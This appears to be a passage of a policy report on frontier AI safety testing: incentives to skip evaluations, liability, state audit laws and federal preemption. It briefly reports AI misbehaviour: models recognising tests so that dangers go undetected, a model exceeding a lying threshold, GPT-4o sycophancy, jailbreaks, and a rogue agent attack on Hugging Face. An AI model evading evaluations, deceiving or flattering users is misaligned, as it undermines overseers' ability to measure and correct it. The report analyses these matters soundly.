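OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures. Meta is slightly ahead of Google on its framework, which contains more explicit commitments, but far behind in the index, which also covers research, testing and conduct.

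### Why an unpublished test looks like a missing one

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question if they found no public evidence, whatever the company had done in private. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that red-teamed its models privately would have kept its promise but scored zero on that question.

A score of zero for reporting safety evaluations is more serious, because the companies had promised to publish them. But the promise covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, and some of the 16 companies mostly don't develop models. So it would be wrong to say that 11 of the 16 broke that promise.

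The figures are more useful as upper limits. If the published claims are true, at most 11 of the 16 companies had run no safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at most four of the nine companies in the index had run no dangerous-capability tests on their flagship models by June 2026. The real numbers are probably lower, because Google and xAI both published results in 2025 for models they had already released. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

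No such limit exists for tests that developers shortened or ran too late. OpenAI got the top score on the White House commitments for a period that includes May 2024, when it squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into a week. A yes-or-no question about red-teaming can't show that tests were rushed. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

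Documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. xAI's draft safety framework contained thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Someone who read only the final version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded the earlier thresholds.

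The graders also have interests of their own. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, neither of which has much to do with testing. Both organisations disclose these facts, which don't affect the counts of who published what.

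### A worked example of the incentive to skip

Developers do sometimes run tests and act on the results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The following invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, illustrates why a company might run some tests and skip others.

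A company is about to release a model. Running a four-week test first would delay the release and cost the company $100 million in sales. The test has a 5% chance of revealing a fault, which the company would then fix, preventing $5 billion of harm. If the harm happened, the company would bear 20% of it through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

On average, the test prevents 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million of harm. The company's share of that is $50 million.

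| | For the company | For society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $50 million | $250 million |
| Cost of the delay | $100 million | At most $100 million |
| Result of testing | Loses $50 million | Gains at least $150 million |

The cost to society is "at most" $100 million because some of the lost sales go to competitors, whose customers still get a product. Society would be much better off with the test, but a company that cares only about its own money skips it, even if nobody there is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

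In general, such a company runs a test only if

*chance of preventing the harm × size of the harm × company's share of the harm > cost of testing.*

Liability changes how much of the harm the company bears. With the other numbers fixed, the company breaks even on testing at 40%. At 60%, testing saves it $150 million and costs $100 million, so it tests. The share could plausibly be as low as 20%, because victims may never learn which company was responsible or may be unable to prove what caused their injury, as the families suing over ChatGPT may find. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so its share falls as the possible harm grows.

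SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation, which makes almost no difference here. If the company were certain to be caught, skipping the tests would cost it $51 million instead of $50 million, still far less than the $100 million cost of testing. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for testing to be the cheaper choice, or $100 million if the regulator caught only half of the companies that skipped. A finding against the company might also help people sue it, which could matter much more than the fine.

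Suppose a rival that released first would take $60 million of the lost sales, and the company would lose the other $40 million because customers had to wait. The rival faces the same choice. This table shows the company's result in each case, compared with both skipping the test.

| | Rival skips | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company skips | 0 | Gains $60 million |
| Company tests | Loses $50 million | Gains $10 million |

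The company is $50 million better off skipping, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both skip, even though each would be $10 million better off if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The example also shows the weakness of promising to be careful as long as competitors are. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found such conditions in leading developers' frameworks and warned that they encourage a race to the bottom. In the example, the promise fails because each company would gain by breaking it while the other kept it. A rule that bound both companies, with a penalty above $50 million, would leave both better off than if neither tested. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason to ask for regulation. That may be part of why OpenAI, which originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging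 Face attack.

The result depends most on the 5% estimate, which is also the number a company knows least about before it tests. If the chance were 1%, the test would prevent only $50 million of harm on average, and skipping it might be right for society too. But managers who have already set a launch date have a reason to underestimate the chance.

The example also suggests that developers will run cheap automated tests and avoid slow, expensive ones. The index is consistent with that, since it found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. They are among the most direct ways to measure the danger, but they need participants, supervision and time.

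### Respectable reasons for not testing or not publishing

Some developers skip or withhold evaluations for better reasons than money.

Many updates are small, and repeating every test for each one would waste staff time that could go to riskier models. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require a new report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. But developers can't always tell in advance which updates matter. OpenAI, for example, expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be subtle. A sensible compromise is to run a short set of automated tests on every update and a full evaluation whenever the results change a lot. A developer that changes a model after testing it can at least disclose the change, as Google did for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

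A second reason is that many tests have become too easy for new models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the hacking puzzles in one standard set, and Anthropic said the latest models had mastered nearly all tests of that type. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one, so a developer can reasonably drop it, but the developer then needs a harder test. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack widely used software with strong defences, such as web browsers, and rated the model below Critical because it couldn't produce a complete working attack on its own. If no harder test exists, the developer should assume the model may have the dangerous ability.

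Models can also recognise tests, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Good results are therefore less reassuring, but bad behaviour is still alarming even if the model suspected it was being tested. When tests are unreliable, it is better to keep testing, report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, and compare the results with records of real use. Stopping would leave the developer with less evidence without improving safety.

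Developers have good reason to withhold dangerous details from a report. A detailed account of how a model helped plan a biological attack could help someone else plan one, and a description of how a company guards its model's weights could help someone steal them. But a developer can publish that it ran a test, roughly how, and what it concluded, and give the sensitive details to a government or an outside evaluator. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about the security of model weights could undermine that security, but they found that at least one company had met each of their criteria on the subject, which suggests that the others could say more without much risk.

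There is also a shortage of testers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking companies' claims. The assessment relied on public information, so it may miss what some governments do in secret. Private testers are often not fully independent, since the developers may pay them.

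The shortage of testers is a good reason to test the most capable models first and for longest, but it doesn't justify releasing a powerful model with no outside test. Even a brief or inexpensive test can find a lot. The UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 cost less than $50. Large developers could pay for more testers through a shared fund that they don't control.

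### Whether liability discourages testing

Making developers pay for harm should encourage them to test, but it could also discourage them. A court can order a company to hand over its internal results, and a bad result is evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test.

Meta's internal research has caused it this kind of trouble by giving New Mexico more evidence to cite in a lawsuit. The state sued the company in December 2023, alleging that its platforms failed to protect minors from harassment by adults. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, early documents in the case revealed that 100,000 child users were harassed every day. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that the complaint cited newly unredacted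 documents, made public in January 2024, as evidence of Meta's "historical reluctance" to keep children safe.

In January 2026 the state turned to Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. A news story republished by LexisNexis reports that some of Meta's safety staff had objected to building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual conversations. Meta released the chatbots in early 2024. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its staff's recommendations, though the documents it cited include no messages or memos by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents to create a false picture.

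Meta's own red-team results came out in the same case the following month and showed that one of its AI character products had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. Meta replied that it had never released the product. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) confirms both points in its headline.

On those facts, Meta used the test properly. It looked for a danger, found one and kept the product from the public, and it still got a damaging headline. A lawyer at another company could reasonably worry about that. But the record is also a good defence, because it shows that Meta acted on a bad result. Without the test, Meta might have released the product and faced claims from children it had harmed.

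Meta's reply covers only the product it held back. The state can still ask whether the characters already available to teenagers had similar weaknesses, and what Meta did about them after seeing the results. In January Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. This reduced the risk from then on, but the characters had already been available for about two years.

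The worked example shows when the fear of creating evidence would change a company's decision. Suppose a jury punishes a company that releases a product despite a bad result by making it bear 60% of the harm, while a company that never tested still bears 20%. The company has three choices:

- skip the test, at an expected cost of $50 million
- test and fix any fault, at a cost of $100 million
- test without delaying the release and ignore a bad result, at an expected cost of $150 million

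The heavier penalty rightly makes ignoring a bad result the worst choice, but it doesn't make testing more attractive than skipping the test. A company that expects to be tempted to ignore a bad result is still better off not testing. The objection therefore holds for a legal system that punishes only companies that knew about a fault. If a company that never tested also had to pay for more than 40% of the harm, testing and fixing the fault would become the cheapest choice.

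American law already partly removes the incentive to avoid testing, since claims for negligence and strict liability can succeed against a company that never ran a test. But punitive damages usually depend on what the company knew, so some of that incentive remains. A legal duty to test, with a substantial penalty for breaching it, would reduce it further.

It is unclear how often fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing. The three studies can't show this, because a company that stopped testing on legal advice looks the same from outside as one that kept its results private. The fear seems more likely to affect what companies write down and publish than whether they test, since they need test results to fix their products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments can expose a developer to liability, but argues that this exposure is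 the accountability the frameworks are supposed to provide.

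## How regulators, courts and the public judge developers

A legal duty to test works only if someone can check whether developers complied and can act if they didn't. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions of accountability from political theory. An overseer must be able to observe what a company did, make the company justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three when it regulates medical devices that use AI. The agency reviews the evidence before a device goes on sale, consults expert committees in public and can later withdraw its authorisation. No US law gives an agency all these powers over frontier models, so regulators and courts have to rely on narrower standards.

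### Four standards

| Standard | What the accuser must prove | Weak point | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer keep its own published rules? | What the rule required at the time, and that the developer did something else | The developer writes the rule and can make it vague | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra, Grok Code Fast 1 |
| Did it perform an assessment the law requires? | That the duty applied, and that the assessment is missing, late or inadequate | A poor assessment can pass for a good one | Grok's image editing |
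| Did it take reasonable care against foreseeable harm? | That a careful company would have foreseen the harm and acted differently, and that this would have prevented the injury | Causation is hard to prove, and somebody usually has to get hurt first | *Raine v. OpenAI*, *Benavides v. Tesla* |
| Did it mislead people about its safety? | A statement that was false or likely to mislead | A developer that says little is hard to catch | California's suit against OpenAI, the eight states' suits |

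A developer can meet one standard and fail another. OpenAI may well have followed its own rules when it tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and a jury could still find the company careless about other harms. Conversely, Grok Code Fast 1 scored far above xAI's limit for lying, but nobody has shown that it injured anyone.

Two of the standards, on broken rules and misleading statements, depend on what the developer chose to say, so a company can reduce its exposure to both by saying less. DeepSeek, for example, probably broke no promise by staying silent about R1. The standards on reasonable care and legally required assessments apply whatever a company says, so they protect better against developers that learn to keep quiet.

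### What reasonable care requires

American courts often judge care by what an industry normally does, but following common practice isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

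Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the comparison into a formula. A company is careless if

*B < P × L,*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

In the earlier worked example, a test cost $100 million and had a 5% chance of preventing $5 billion of harm. *P × L* is therefore $250 million, which is more than the test cost, so a company that skipped it would be careless under Hand's formula. Skipping the test was still more profitable because the company would bear only part of the harm, whereas *L* includes the harm to everyone.

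Juries rarely get such clear numbers. A developer that never ran the test can say it had no reason to put the chance as high as 5%. The plaintiff would then need other evidence that the danger was foreseeable, such as warnings from staff or published results for similar models.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight for this reason. A plaintiff could cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which developers are free to ignore, as evidence of what a reasonable company does. If courts accept this, good practice at one laboratory could raise the standard for its competitors. The business groups in the Tesla appeal want courts to take the opposite approach.

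Liability rules for nuclear power are stricter. Kierans and colleagues explain that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by other people if its security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to blame a user who had jailbroken a poorly protected model. However, American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available, so victims of a very large accident might not recover everything they lost.

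### Illinois's compulsory audits

California's SB 53 relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from such self-reporting to independent verification. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It covers the same very large models as SB 53 and, from 1 January 2028, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

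The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with relevant technical experience. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
2. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may ban copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read the material on its premises.
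3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The Senate's text gives state officials only a redacted copy too, but the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the signed act as giving them the full report. If officials see only the redacted copy, the state will still depend on the developer to redact the report fairly.

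The auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal reasoning and recorded an outside opinion on the ambiguous rule. But because the audits are annual, that opinion might have come months after the release.

Illinois defines a critical safety incident almost as California does, so its reporting rule probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois, compared with 15 days in California.

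Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027, a year before the audits.

### California's laws on auditors and chatbots

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. One of the laws, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 2028, a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also have procedures for removing an auditor that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

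If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show a jury the audit as evidence of care, but the audit doesn't make the developer immune from liability. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit and to look for a lenient auditor.

A California law will allow only registered auditors to sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029, and the public will be able to report misconduct by them, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair their independence.

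Legislators softened the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final summary mentions such a ban only during the audit. An auditor could therefore hope for a job offer soon after signing a favourable report. Industry associations, including TechCA, had opposed the bill in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

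A day after signing the auditor laws, Newsom signed SB 1119. The part known as Adam's Law covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the National Law Review, an operator that lets children use such a chatbot must document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version. It must also document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

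Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It would struggle to defend a similar omission under the law if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and the update as a substantial modification, though OpenAI could dispute both points.

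The first independent child-safety audits are due by January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. Operators must repeat them every two years and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

If a child suffers actual harm, families can sue over some of the law's requirements, such as the crisis protocol and the default limits on children's use, but not over the risk assessment. A parent who discovers that a company never assessed its chatbot's risks will have to persuade a prosecutor to act on that failure, or use it as evidence in a different claim.

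### New York's own evaluators

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds match those in California and Illinois. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the main duties of large developers are to register with the state, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases.

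New York is building more capacity to check companies itself, though it does not require annual audits. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

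The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the new office review developers' frameworks. An evaluator that runs its own tests could find dangers missing from a developer's framework. To do this well, though, it would need access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which developers have often been reluctant to share.

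### Who pays the auditor

| Place | Who checks the developer | Who pays | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A private auditor chosen by the developer | The developer | The fee can't depend on the result |
| California (SB 813) | A private auditor designated by the state, if the developer wants one | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | The fee can't depend on the result |
| New York | A state office and a university centre | Developers' payments to the state; the centre has $55 million in donations and capital | A developer doesn't choose its evaluator |

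The payments to the state of New York come from WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to approve a client, but the developer still decides whom to hire next year. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit, so an auditor that lost one of them after a harsh report would lose much of its possible business, and its competitors would notice. This can make auditors cautious even without an illegal promise or payment.

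A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors by assigning them to companies, or by paying them from a fund that every developer must contribute to. New York's arrangement is closer to this, because a developer that dislikes a finding can't stop paying the state. But public evaluators can have loyalties of their own, as critics of CAISI's report on DeepSeek complained. An evaluator that relies on donations should disclose its donors.

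### What Washington has done

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on the debate over whether it should. President Trump has issued executive orders instead. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order cannot repeal a state law, but a court might strike one down if the task force sued.

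A later order created a voluntary system for frontier models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides how much computing power brings a model within the system's scope. Because the system is voluntary, courts have little to enforce.

The White House has also intervened before state bills became law. In February 2026 it told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and called it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

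Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The House's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could have ended Illinois's audits before they began.

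Lori Trahan, the Democrat who introduced the House bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has since been rewriting it. Her November outline would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto bills they pass.

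The federal government can already stop a model in some circumstances, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls don't depend on whether a developer tested its model carefully. A statutory duty of care would at least give the government and the developer a standard for arguing about whether it had.

### The case against these laws

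Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, argues that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state. His objection has limited force against the frontier laws in Illinois, New York and California, which reserve their most expensive duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model could arguably still owe a basic report in Illinois, because the state counts the computing power used for a model's original training even when someone else retrains it.

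The cost argument is stronger against Adam's Law. Operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt from its audit requirement until 2032, but a small company that offers children a companion chatbot still has to write a risk assessment, build parental controls and follow many design rules. A large company can spread that expense over far more users. But a small company's chatbot can hurt a child just as badly, so a complete exemption would be hard to justify.

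Schruers' group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so we can't use it to work out what one annual audit would cost.

TechNet, another industry group, made a better objection to the Illinois bill. It told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. His reply covered who would audit, but not what they should measure. California's working groups on standards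 may help, though the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors, and Illinois's audits start in January 2028.

The newsletter AI Central argues that the companies whose engineering caused the Hugging Face attack largely wrote the political response to it, and that the response favours firms that can afford lawyers and compliance teams. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and legislators amended it partly to address Anthropic's concerns. On the day the bill passed the House, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has risk tiers but few firm safeguards. Under the law, an auditor will check whether OpenAI follows rules that the company wrote itself.

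But a law the industry supports can still be strong. As the example of two competing companies showed, even selfish developers can gain from a rule that binds them both. The bill, which the Illinois House passed 110 to 0, goes further than the laws OpenAI and Anthropic already faced by requiring outside audits.

AI Central also overstates two points. It says developers of open-weight models can't accept outside evaluators because they have no central organisation, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all companies with offices and staff. It also says none of the proposed remedies deals with containing models under test, but OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53 to training and evaluation, and the frameworks Illinois requires must cover models that get around oversight inside the company. An auditor could examine containment under the Illinois requirement, but only to check whether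 the developer had done what it promised.

### What the public says

AI was a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said the two subjects weighed heavily on their choice.

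This shows that the subject mattered to voters, but not how they judge developers. People worried about electricity bills, people worried about untested models and people who want faster AI development could all give the same answer. The question also didn't measure whether voters trust OpenAI more than Google, or would accept a later release in return for more testing. An exit poll leaves out everyone who didn't vote, including the teenagers whom several of the lawsuits concern.

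Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because these votes have consequences, they are better evidence of conviction than poll answers, but they were about data centres rather than safety tests.

### How people divide blame

Jurors are members of the public who must assign blame after hearing evidence from both sides. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* thought the driver was mainly at fault but that Tesla still deserved heavy punishment.

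One verdict can't show how the public would divide blame. Those jurors had heard testimony that most people never will, and they had to divide the blame between the driver and the company. People may blame a "rogue" AI agent for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but a court has to attribute the agent's conduct to a person or an organisation. Developers therefore benefit when the public blames the machine, though this won't help them much in court.

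### Whether users and investors leave

People can disapprove of a company's safety record and keep using its products. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply in the months after Cisco showed how easily attackers could jailbreak R1. The model was new, so rapid growth was likely whatever the tests found, and many users may never have heard of the tests. Still, the growth suggests that a widely reported safety failure was not enough to stop people adopting a cheap and capable model.

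Some users want behaviour that a safety test should catch, such as GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's editing of photographs to undress people. Customers who rely on a model for work have more reason to leave after a failure, but switching may be expensive for a business that has built its software around one developer's models.

Investors can react within days when a company's shares trade publicly. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026. That scandal concerned the company's leadership, not a failed or missing safety test. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so there was no daily share price from which to judge whether investors saw the decision as responsible or as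 a costly delay.
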